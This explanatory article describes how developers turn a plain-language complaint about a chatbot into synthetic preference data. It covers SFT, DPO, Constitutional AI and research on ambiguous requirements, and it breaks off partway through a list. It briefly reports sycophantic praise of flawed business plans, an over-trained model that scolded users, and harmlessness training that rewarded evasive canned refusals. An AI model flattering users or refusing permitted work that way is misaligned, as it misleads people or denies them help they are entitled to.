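# Turning Plain-Language Descriptions of Unwanted AI Behavior into Training Signal

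## From a complaint to a changed model: the steps and the terms

Training a language model from a plain-language description means turning a short statement of what the model does wrong into examples that change how it behaves. The statement may come from a user, a tester or a manager who has noticed a chatbot doing the same unwelcome thing again and again. Developers rarely write the examples themselves. They have a language model write them, often thousands at a time. Here is an invented complaint of the kind that sets the process off:

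> It tells people their business plan is great when it isn't. Make it stop.

These fourteen words are a *description*, the complaint writer's own statement of what the model does wrong. The writer's *intent* is the change in behavior they would endorse on seeing concrete cases. A training program can't use either one directly. It needs example conversations marked to show which behavior is better, and getting from the description to those examples takes several steps.

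### From the sentence to the examples

Someone first has to settle on a *reading* of the complaint, a definite interpretation that a person or a program could apply to a case. One developer might decide that when a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw, the model should name the flaw and not call the plan great. Another might take the same complaint to mean that the model should stop praising plans altogether. Often nobody writes the reading down. The developer pastes the complaint into the instructions for the next model in the chain, and the reading is then whatever that model's output implies.

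That next model is the *generator*, and it writes *synthetic data*, which are training examples from a language model instead of from people. It uses the reading to write prompts, such as a user's plan for a mobile dog-grooming van, and then writes responses, usually two for each prompt. One response shows the fault ("What a fantastic plan!"), and the other shows the correction by pointing out that the van has to wash nineteen dogs a day to cover its lease, while the plan allows for six.

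Labeling turns a prompt and its two responses into a *preference pair*, in which one response is marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training then uses all the pairs to slightly adjust the original model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

Instead of training the model, developers could add the complaint to the instructions it receives at the start of every conversation. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training a model from a single sentence of feedback, argues against this because as such instructions accumulate, every query becomes more expensive and it gets harder to work out which instructions apply. Training also has lasting effects. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language as feedback, contrasts a correction that redirects a single episode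 with one that changes the model's weights and so affects every later interaction. This lasting effect makes a good correction worth the effort, but it also increases the harm a bad one can do.

### Training on demonstrations

Before this stage, a language model trains on an enormous body of text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that developers choose for a particular purpose.

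The simplest kind, *supervised fine-tuning*, uses demonstrations: prompts with a good response to each. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training then searches for weights that make this loss small, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

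$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every demonstration a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities shrink. So each training step shifts the weights slightly to make the demonstrated responses more likely.

For the business-plan complaint, the demonstrations would be only the frank responses. "What a fantastic plan!" would not appear in the data, so training would make it less likely only by making other responses more likely. This effect can be too weak. In a summarization experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning on only the preferred responses did not significantly improve on the starting model.

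### Training on comparisons

A preference pair contains the unwanted response too. To learn from it, developers need some account of how a preference relates to quality, and most use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeler prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

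$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change them.

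The older way of using this model has two stages. First, developers use the labeled pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the scores. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This can move the language model far from ordinary good writing, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number called $\beta$ (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

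Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. It starts from a known result: for any reward, the best possible trade between reward and drift is the model

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

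$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $Z(x)$ term, and it cancels. What remains involves nothing except probabilities that the two models can compute. Write $g_\theta(x,y)$ for a response's gain, the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become since training began:

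$$g_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss on every pair is about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's gain increases relative to the rejected response's. It has no separate term to limit drift because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the reference model inside the loss already limits it.

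A single update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is stronger when the model ranks the pair badly, so a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this weighting, the model could produce nonsense, in one case answering a Reddit post with the word "when" over and over.

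Beta controls how far the pairs can move the model. In the formula for $\pi^*$, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO experiments. A high setting might leave the chatbot nearly as flattering as before, while a low one lets a few thousand synthetic conversations override much of the earlier training. Whatever the setting, beta limits the effect of good and bad lessons equally.

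### Who picks the better response

The formulas take the labels as given. In a synthetic pipeline, the labels usually come from a *judge*, a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. The judge receives the prompt, both responses and a criterion, and returns a verdict, often just "A" or "B". Some pipelines don't need a judge because the generator writes one response by correcting the other, so developers can mark the corrected version as chosen. When there is a judge, it has to interpret the complaint again, and it may understand the complaint differently than the generator did.

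Rafailov and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to evaluate their trained models, and they checked its verdicts against those of human volunteers. On summaries from the DPO model, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time, so by this measure it was as good a judge as a second volunteer.

The wording of the question still mattered. When GPT-4 was asked which summary better covered the important points, it favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and it preferred the DPO model's summary to a rival's in 47% of comparisons. The researchers then added to the question that a good summary is precise and concise and leaves out unimportant details. With the models unchanged, the figure rose to 54%, closer to the volunteers' 58%. GPT-4 was used here for evaluation, but a judge that labels training pairs works from the same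 kind of question.

### Written principles as the source of labels

The best-known early case of using written rules to produce labels on a large scale is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train a model to decline harmful requests without using any human labels for harm. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. When one prompt asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model critique its response under a written principle, and it replied that getting into the wifi would be an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. Finally, they had the model rewrite the response, and the new version advised against getting into the neighbor's wifi.

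The team repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, that model wrote two responses to each prompt. A judge received them as a multiple-choice question with one of 16 comparison principles, such as which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two options became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, at a time when projects typically collected tens of thousands of labels from people. The team then trained a reward model on these comparisons and on human labels for helpfulness, and finished with reinforcement learning (DPO did not yet exist).

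Human raters preferred the resulting model to models trained on human labels for harm. With too much training, however, it scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocations. Bai and colleagues reworded some of the principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, though they judged it by reading samples and give no measurement.

Since then the short lists have grown into long documents, called specifications or *specs*, that set out how a model should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses it to write conversations, responses and rankings for training later versions. Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about the constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as a target for training and evaluation, and acknowledges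 that the company's released models do not yet fully match it.

### One sentence in place of thousands of labels

All of this saves an enormous amount of labor, but the saving also creates a risk. When people label responses, their independent mistakes weaken the training signal without reversing it. If several thousand people each labeled a pair of responses to a business plan, each with an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the labels would still favor the better response by about seven to three, and a Bradley-Terry fit would still rank it higher.

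Suppose one generator interprets "make it stop" to mean that every plan deserves a harsh verdict. It writes ten thousand pairs, and the harsh response is labeled as preferred in all of them, even when the plan is sound. Because the labels are consistent with each other, they would not reveal the error. The training loss would fall as usual, and another ten thousand pairs from the same generator would only reinforce the error.

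Human labeling can have this problem too, since labelers also work from a shared instruction. In the work that preceded Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues asked workers simply to choose the more harmless response. Refusing to answer is harmless, so the workers' choices rewarded evasion, and the resulting model kept giving canned replies such as "I can't answer that". But a person who reads hundreds of cases may notice that the instruction is giving silly results and say so, while a generator working from a pasted complaint will usually keep following it.

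The mistake is also hard to trace in the finished data. Tayal and colleagues rank preference labels as the most compressed form of verbal feedback. If a judge decides that response A is better because it deals with an awkward case that B ignores, training keeps the preference for A and drops the reason. An auditor who opened the file of ten thousand pairs would find harsh responses marked as chosen, with no record of the interpretation that led to those labels.

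A complaint's meaning can also be distorted by inconsistent readings. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare written principles for AI with laws. They argue that ambiguity enters both when someone writes a rule and when someone applies it, and that both kinds carry over directly into the training signal. Under a rule like "minimize harm", a model might count only physical injury in one case and include damage to a reputation in the next. Pairs labeled that way contradict each other, which a careful developer could notice. Courts use appeals and precedent to keep interpretation consistent, but He and colleagues found no counterpart in the pipelines they examined. By their account, most technical research has gone into the final step, where the weights change. That step comes after the generator and the judge have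 already fixed the complaint's meaning.

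## What a plain description leaves open, and how much that harms software projects

Software engineers were working from sentences like the business-plan complaint long before anyone used one to train a language model. A customer writes a *requirement*, a statement of what a system must or must not do. Programmers build something from it, and both find out later whether they had the same thing in mind. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies this process, has useful terms for what a sentence leaves open and some surprising evidence about how often the gaps do damage. None of that evidence concerns training data, so applying it to language models is an inference.

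### The kinds of gap

*Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, by Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, analyzes a made-up requirement for a library's loan system: "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." The requirement has *ambiguity*, meaning several distinct interpretations, at three levels.

The lexical level concerns single words. A month could be 30 days or 31, or it could run to the same-numbered day of the next month, which leaves it unclear what date falls a month after January 30. The syntactic level concerns how the words group together. The deadline might apply only to the notification, or to deleting the user as well. Even after everyone agrees on the words and the grouping, the description can be ambiguous at the semantic level. It may be unclear whether the system has "sent" a notification that never arrives, or whether the notification should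 go to the user or the user's manager.

The business-plan complaint has all of these problems in fourteen words. The lexical problem is that "great" could mean the word itself or any strong praise. A developer who took the first meaning could end up with a model that calls the dog-grooming van "outstanding" instead. The syntactic problem is that "Make it stop" doesn't say what the model should stop doing. It could mean "telling people their plan is great when it isn't" or just "telling people their plan is great". The second reading could lead a developer to ban all praise.

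The semantic problem is easier to miss and probably more serious. The complaint that a model praises bad plans applies whether the model is trying to please the user or has failed to detect that the plans are bad. A model that is trying to please needs examples of candor, but those wouldn't teach the other model to check the numbers. If developers gave that model only examples of candor, it might learn to sound critical about plans whose flaws it still can't find.

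Gervasi and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from *vagueness*. An ambiguous sentence has several separate meanings, each of them clear, while a vague one covers a continuous range with no obvious place to draw a line. "Great" is both ambiguous and vague. If the van must wash nineteen dogs a day, a plan for six is an easy case, but a plan for seventeen is harder to judge. The complaint doesn't provide a cutoff, so the generator sets one through the plans it happens to invent and the responses it writes to them.

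Other gaps come from missing detail. *Abstraction* means leaving detail out, often on purpose. The complaint writer put "people" because it doesn't matter who is asking, and listing every type of user would have made the complaint worse. *Absence* is the extreme case, with no information at all about some aspect. The library requirement omits the wording of the notification, yet the finished system will have to send some particular text. The complaint omits tone, yet the generator will have to write its responses in some tone. The complaint also doesn't cover plans that are too sketchy to judge, or bad novels.

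Information can be missing because the writer forgot it, chose to omit it, or couldn't put it into words. Gervasi and colleagues criticize earlier research for lumping these cases together, since they call for different remedies. Suppose a complaint comes from a small-business adviser who watched clients sign leases after a chatbot praised their plans. To the adviser, a great plan is one that a bank would lend against. Everyone in the office knows that, so the adviser doesn't think to write it down, but a simple question would bring out this unstated assumption. The adviser may also be able to tell within a minute that a plan is hopeless without being able to list the signs. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people have but can't easily articulate. A question won't bring it out so easily, though showing the adviser a few plans might.

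### Saying only what to stop

A request to stop a behavior is a negative requirement, which rules out that behavior but leaves open what should replace it. A model told to stop praising weak plans could comply by naming the main flaw, declining to give an opinion, listing generic pros and cons, or insulting the user.

In ordinary software, a prohibition often makes clear what the program should do instead. If customers must not withdraw more than their balance, the program refuses the withdrawal. A language model, however, has to reply to every message, and there are many ways to respond to a plan without calling it great. A preference pair needs a chosen response as well as a rejected one. The description of the unwanted behavior comes almost verbatim from the complaint, but the complaint writer never said what the model should do instead. The generator has to guess, and training makes the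 guessed behavior more likely.

A positive requirement such as "name the most serious flaw in the plan" also leaves many things unspecified, including how bluntly to name the flaw. But it rules out evasive answers and generic lists, and a judge could check whether a response meets it.

### Does ambiguity ruin projects?

Many software engineers would say that the first job is to eliminate these gaps. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it, and that disastrous failures can follow. For *Practitioners' perceptions on requirements smells*, Gentili and Falessi (2025) interviewed ten experienced people at the Italian branch of the defense company MBDA and then surveyed 58. Eight of the ten interviewees put ambiguity among the three most severe faults a requirement can have, and it came first in the survey for both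 severity and frequency.

Those are opinions, though, and people recall an ambiguity that caused a disaster more easily than the many that caused nothing. Measuring the harm requires tracing actual bugs back to specific sentences. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) of the University of Amsterdam did this for a failed project.

Project X (a pseudonym used for confidentiality) was a large data-processing system with a mapping component and a rule engine. The initial estimate was 10,000 hours, but the work took more than 40,000, or about 21 person-years. The project was cancelled in May 2009, after an independent test team had found over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

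The researchers first checked whether the requirements were as unclear as the contractor thought. They sampled 102 of the 279 and tested them in three ways:

- **A panel.** Three experienced professionals with no prior knowledge of the project spent two and a half days writing down what each requirement meant to them. They then met to compare their interpretations, and had to support any difference with an argument or an example. They disagreed about 66 of the 102, and for 25 of those each of the three had a different interpretation.
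- **A systematic review.** De Bruijn and a software engineer went through the sample with a checklist of ambiguity types. They found 82 ambiguous requirements, 58 of which contained vagueness. (The paper later gives 83, which is also what its cross-tabulation adds up to. The same table gives 65 for the panel.)
- **A parser.** A program that analyzes Dutch grammar found more than one possible structure for 94 requirements, with an average of 33 structures each.

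By any of these measures, the document was highly ambiguous, but not every ambiguity matters. The checklist flagged 28 requirements that the panel had interpreted in only one way. Researchers call such ambiguities *innocuous* because a second meaning is possible but no reader would seriously consider it. An ambiguity is *nocuous* if more than one meaning is still plausible in context.

A requirement can leave a question open even when its readers agree on what it means. The panel had no trouble with a requirement for an overview of old and new values with "difference percentages". All three members took it to mean the difference between the two values as a percentage. But the requirement doesn't specify whether that is a percentage of the old value or the new one, so a programmer would have to choose.

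De Bruijn and Dekkers then turned to the bugs. The test team had reported 109 serious issues that concerned the requirements. The researchers read them all, picked out five that looked like products of ambiguity, and added 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers had rejected it because of another valid reading, and clearer wording would have prevented the clash. They also excluded cases in which the testers simply disliked a design choice that the contractor was free to make. This is what they found:

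| Cause | Issues |
| --- | --- |
| Incorrect implementation, as the contractor acknowledged | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature existed, but the testers didn't know about it | 3 |
| Issue not reproducible | 3 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement was vague, calling for batch processing "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor spent roughly 550 hours, about 2% of the budget overrun, speeding up the processing, and it remained unclear how fast it had to be.

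The largest category, the 27 incorrect implementations, deserves some suspicion because it could include cases where a programmer misread a requirement and the contractor later admitted the mistake. But the contractor believed that ambiguity was to blame and would presumably have been glad to mention it, so these admissions are fairly credible.

The researchers examined 13 of the 27 more closely and found that nine had no corresponding requirement. The testers had asked for improvements, which the contractor found reasonable and labeled as bugs without much discussion. Together with the five missing requirements, that makes at least 14 of the 40 issues that concerned something nobody had written down. Only one came from ambiguous wording. If descriptions of model behavior are similar, asking the complaint writer what they left out is a better use of time than debating the meaning of "great".

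De Bruijn and Dekkers also rewrote five requirements that both human tests had found ambiguous. This took half a day and increased the average length from 25 words to 46. The panel then agreed on the meaning of four. The fifth still contained a vague word, and removing it would have meant prescribing a particular solution, which the customer had not wanted to do. The researchers didn't check whether the new versions matched the customer's intention, so the panel may have agreed on meanings the customer would reject.

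### Why Project X coped

The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, so the project team held workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design, although the customer never formally approved it. The budget for the workshops was 180 hours, less than half a percent of the time the project eventually took. The requirements document stayed ambiguous, but the developers could also draw on the workshops and the design.

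An example from Gervasi and colleagues shows how a conversation can close a gap. A real-estate appraiser told an analyst that she searches for similar properties in the same area and then compares them with the one she is valuing. "This work takes a lot of time," she added. The analyst assumed she meant the comparison, and software based on that assumption would have sped up the wrong step. He discovered his mistake only when he summarized what he had understood and she told him that the search was what took so long.

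De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that a document with obvious faults may be safer than one that looks good, because people are more likely to question it. The biggest danger is what they call, after the requirements expert Donald Gause, *unconscious disambiguation*, in which a reader settles on one meaning of an ambiguous sentence without noticing that there is another. One of the engineers whom Gentili and Falessi interviewed likewise said from experience that ambiguity costs little if it is evident early on, but that the cost can be very high if it remains hidden until the final tests or later.

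*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) gives an example from a television show. One character texts another: "If you're coming to the party, bring cupcakes. If not, no problem." The second sentence could mean that it's fine to stay away or that it's fine to come without cupcakes. The recipient can text back to ask which is meant, but only if they notice both meanings.

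Gervasi and colleagues sort ambiguities by who has noticed them. If a customer writes "within a month" loosely and the programmer realizes this, the programmer can use whatever limit is convenient. If the programmer doesn't realize it, the customer may get an unnecessarily precise calendar that accounts for leap years. The risk is greater when the customer had one meaning in mind and didn't see the others. A programmer who does see them may wrongly assume that any will do. If neither notices the ambiguity, the software will be right only by chance, and that chance shrinks with each additional reader, since the testers and the people who write the manual must also happen to pick the intended meaning.

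The person who wrote the complaint is probably unaware of most of the gaps in those fourteen words. The generator, the judge, and the developer who writes the final tests also read the complaint.

### Looking for ambiguities that nobody noticed

In *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (2013), Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues studied a 205-requirement project that, unlike Project X, succeeded. According to Ribeiro, they examined 100 defects, attributed three to ambiguity, and estimated that those three would cost very little to repair.

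Ribeiro was not convinced, because a random sample of defects can easily miss a rare ambiguity that does enormous damage. (The objection is weaker against de Bruijn and Dekkers, who read all 109 serious issues and deliberately included the most suspicious ones.) She therefore looked for the ambiguities people are least likely to notice, such as a misplaced "only", a "this" that could refer to several things, and a plural that could mean each item or all of them together. She searched 277 pages of requirements from three completed projects at one company and found 18 cases.

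She then took the four most worrying ones to the chief requirements engineers, who had not been aware of any of them. One affected the choice of data structures, and another had five possible interpretations. Yet none had caused any trouble that the engineers knew of, because everyone on each team had apparently understood the requirement the same way. In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) present this work as a determined attempt to disprove the two earlier results. The attempt failed, and they conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same interpretation, whether consciously or not.

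Four ambiguities are not many, and the evidence that they were harmless is what three chief engineers remembered. If a whole team had misunderstood a requirement and the customer had never complained, this method would have counted the ambiguity as harmless. Still, the results from all five projects are consistent, and the engineers gave a plausible explanation: experience, common sense and a good understanding of how the business operated. The teams had filled the gaps in the text with knowledge they shared with each other and, it seems, with the customer.

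### Working from the text alone

The findings are different when people have to interpret a requirement without discussing it. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) asked 25 participants from industry and universities to turn four short requirements into diagrams of the things a system deals with and the connections between them. The participants were not allowed to communicate with each other. They received requirements without defects and requirements with passive verbs, ambiguous pronouns or both, and the researchers compared the results.

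In one requirement, a data processing unit stores telemetric data for scientific evaluation, and "it" must comply with certain data storage principles. Grammatically, "it" could be the unit, the data or the evaluation. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the participants' diagrams and used it to simulate 6,000 results for each type of requirement. An ambiguous pronoun led to more wrong connections than a defect-free requirement in 44.6% of the comparisons and to fewer in 5.2%, and the rest were ties. In an earlier experiment that Frattini and colleagues cite, students misinterpreted between 20% and 37% of ambiguous pronouns.

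Passive verbs were much less harmful. They led to more wrong connections in 11.5% of the comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, which is no real difference, but they made missing connections somewhat more likely. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) recounts that textbooks had advised engineers to avoid the passive because it can hide who is supposed to act, despite a lack of evidence that the passive caused problems and even some evidence that it didn't.

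Researchers in the field now use a stricter test. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) counts a flaw in a requirement as a defect only if it harms some later activity, and notes that some supposed defects have turned out to help. The same test would suit descriptions of model behavior. Deciding whether the model should give any praise at all to a flawed plan would change thousands of training examples, while deciding whether "people" includes companies would change almost none.

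Ribeiro's teams coped with unclear references, while the participants in the experiment often got them wrong. The comparison is loose because the studies measured different things, and a wrong line in a diagram may never become a bug. But the difference may arise partly because the teams had colleagues and shared knowledge of the business, whereas the participants had only a sentence to work from. Ambiguous pronouns seemed to cause fewer wrong connections among participants who knew more about the subject, but the data were too sparse to establish this.

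### A generator that never asks

A generator working from a pasted complaint can't discuss it with the writer in a workshop or ask colleagues who know the business. It is in a position more like that of the experiment's participants than that of Project X's developers, so the reassuring results from real projects may not apply to it. This is an inference, but there is now some direct evidence that language models do something very like unconscious disambiguation.

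*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes what happens when models that write code receive programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. If a model writes a different program each time, a developer can see that something is wrong. On average, the programs did become less consistent, by a factor of 2.79. But on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, each model wrote ten programs per task, and for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, all ten behaved identically.

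The researchers call this semantic collapse. It isn't always harmful, because ten identical programs can all be right. But the models often missed the intended interpretation, and a developer who saw ten identical programs wouldn't know that the description was incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct interpretation here than in Ribeiro's projects, where the engineers had learned the customer's business. Ten programs may agree only because the same model wrote them. Similarly, a generator and a judge built on the same model could share an interpretation of "make it stop" that the complaint writer doesn't.

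The models did much better on two other sets of tasks, whose descriptions include sample inputs and the correct outputs. Those samples made up for some of the missing information. Similarly, someone with a complaint about a chatbot could attach one or two of the conversations that prompted the complaint, along with the reply they wanted.

The main argument against this concern is that capable models are good at working out what people want. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tests this by leaving requirements out of prompts and checking whether models meet them anyway. On average, models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements in at least 98% of cases. Stronger models guessed more of them. The paper also found that models would have guessed 65.2% of the requirements developers had actually written into their prompts, so much of what people write in prompts may be redundant. The models tested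 included OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3, which are almost two years old, so current models can probably guess more.

A generator may well infer that a person who objects to flattery doesn't want insults either. It can fill in many of the assumptions that the complaint writer thought too obvious to mention, so a developer would waste time spelling them all out.

But guessing was also unreliable. When a prompt left out a requirement, the models performed 22.6% worse on it on average. A model could guess a requirement correctly with one prompt and miss it with another. When developers switched to a new version of a model, performance on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to get worse as performance on stated ones. If the same happens with generators, a developer who regenerates the training data with a newer model could get a different interpretation of the same complaint.

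Another reason for doubt is that the requirements models guessed were often things they do by default, such as starting with a short summary or avoiding special characters. People write complaints about the places where the default is wrong, so a generator's defaults are a poor guide to the part of a response that a complaint is about, though they can fill in the rest. Using a more capable model as the generator would help, since it may not share the fault. But the adviser would still have to mention judging plans by whether a bank would lend against them.

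Letting the generator ask questions can help, but only if it notices that the description is ambiguous. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which AI agents had to fix software bugs from incomplete reports. The agents fixed more bugs when they could get the missing information through follow-up exchanges, but they had trouble detecting that the instructions were ambiguous. A generator that has settled on one meaning will likewise write pairs without asking.

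A developer can avoid this problem by not leaving the decision to the generator. The appraiser's analyst discovered his mistake by summarizing, which requires no suspicion that anything is wrong. A generator could also summarize before it writes any training data, by stating how it interprets the complaint, listing its assumptions, and describing what it would have the chatbot write about the dog-grooming van. The developer would then show this summary to the adviser who wrote the complaint, and might learn in ten minutes that the adviser wants the chatbot to start with the lease.

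## Finding ambiguity by comparing independent readings

A summary from the generator gives the adviser one reading to correct. It leaves out readings the generator never considered, and it may be ambiguous itself. Almost anyone would approve "point out serious flaws," but people may disagree about which flaws are serious. A developer can find more of the ambiguities by having several readers independently apply the complaint to the same cases and comparing their answers. The developer can then rewrite the complaint or ask the adviser about the cases where the answers differ.

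### Searching the text directly

People are bad at finding the ambiguities in a complaint by reading it carefully. In *Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories* (2019), Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and colleagues divided 57 master's students into 28 groups and gave them real software requirements. The students looked for pairs of terms that might mean the same thing, such as "media gallery" and "gallery". Each group spent half an hour on one project with pen and paper, and half an hour on another with a tool that colored possibly ambiguous terms.

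The groups found 37% of the ambiguities on a reference list with pen and paper and 25% with the tool. Of the pairs they marked by hand, 60% were on the list, compared with 51% of those they marked with the tool, a difference that could be chance. The comparison somewhat understates what tools can do, because this one was a slow prototype that the students had barely practiced with, and a current language model would probably do better than its word statistics. The groups were also inconsistent. Four groups examined each project, one of them with the tool, and together they marked more than 1,032 ambiguities, but all four groups found the same one only twice.

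A reader working alone has to imagine a second meaning to notice an ambiguity. When several people's readings are compared, each person only has to supply their own. The panel that read Project X's requirements worked this way.

### Measuring a split

Suppose a developer gives five judges the business-plan complaint and a chatbot's reply, and asks whether the reply has the fault the complaint describes. A user shared the plan for the dog-grooming van, which can't earn enough to cover its lease, and the chatbot replied, "Promising idea, and people love their pets! Just keep an eye on that lease." Three judges say yes because the reply encourages a hopeless plan. Two say no because it doesn't call the plan great and does mention the lease.

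A common measure of such a split is *entropy*, which comes from information theory. If $p(y)$ is the share of the panel that gives answer $y$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

For the five judges, this gives

$$H = -(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.4 \log_2 0.4) \approx 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97$$

With five judges, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a four-to-one split has 0.72, and a three-to-two split has 0.97. The maximum for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit, which five judges can't reach because it requires an even split.

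The developer can average the entropy over a few hundred cases to see how much revision the complaint needs, but the individual cases are more useful. The van case shows that the complaint doesn't settle whether mild encouragement counts as calling a plan great. The developer might add, "Don't encourage someone to go ahead with a plan that has a fatal flaw, whatever words you use." The judges would then judge the cases again, along with some new ones to check whether the rewrite helps beyond the examples that prompted it.

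It also helps to let judges answer "it depends", because when a judge has to choose yes or no, a guess looks the same as a firm opinion. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more and allowed them to answer "depends" or "equal preference". Every model gave one of those two answers at least 48% of the time.

### Reading rules like statutes

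He and colleagues tested this method on 56 rules that they adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. They took real conversations from WildChat, a large collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT, and had five openly available models judge whether each response complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations.

The most divisive rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and protection from discrimination. The panel failed to agree on it in 94% of conversations, perhaps because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a soup recipe, one judge could decide that the recipe breaks the rule because it doesn't recognize any rights, and another could find nothing to object to.

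Courts interpret statutes using long-established rules of thumb called *canons*. He et al. turned twelve of these into instructions for the judges. A "narrow" instruction was to apply the words as written without guessing at their purpose, and a "broad" one was to ask what the rule's designer wanted to achieve. Another was to treat any list in a rule as complete. A judge following the narrow instruction would probably excuse "Promising idea" in the van case, while one following the broad instruction would condemn it.

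The researchers tested these instructions on the five rules that divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy with no instruction, with the instruction that worked best for each rule, and with the one that worked worst.

| Rule, shortened | No instruction | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
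| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most instructions helped, but no single one was best for every rule, and some created disagreement where there had been none. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions resolved more disagreement than it introduced. Agreement under an instruction also doesn't show the developer which interpretation is right. Judges told to read the rule narrowly could all accept the reply about the van, while judges told to read it broadly could all reject it, and the entropy would be zero in both groups.

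He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. For this they used one model as the judge and gave it each of the twelve instructions in turn, which produced twelve interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers used two methods to steer it:

- **Prompting.** The smaller model saw three conversations that had divided the interpreters and wrote ten new versions of the rule. The version with the least disagreement went into the next round.
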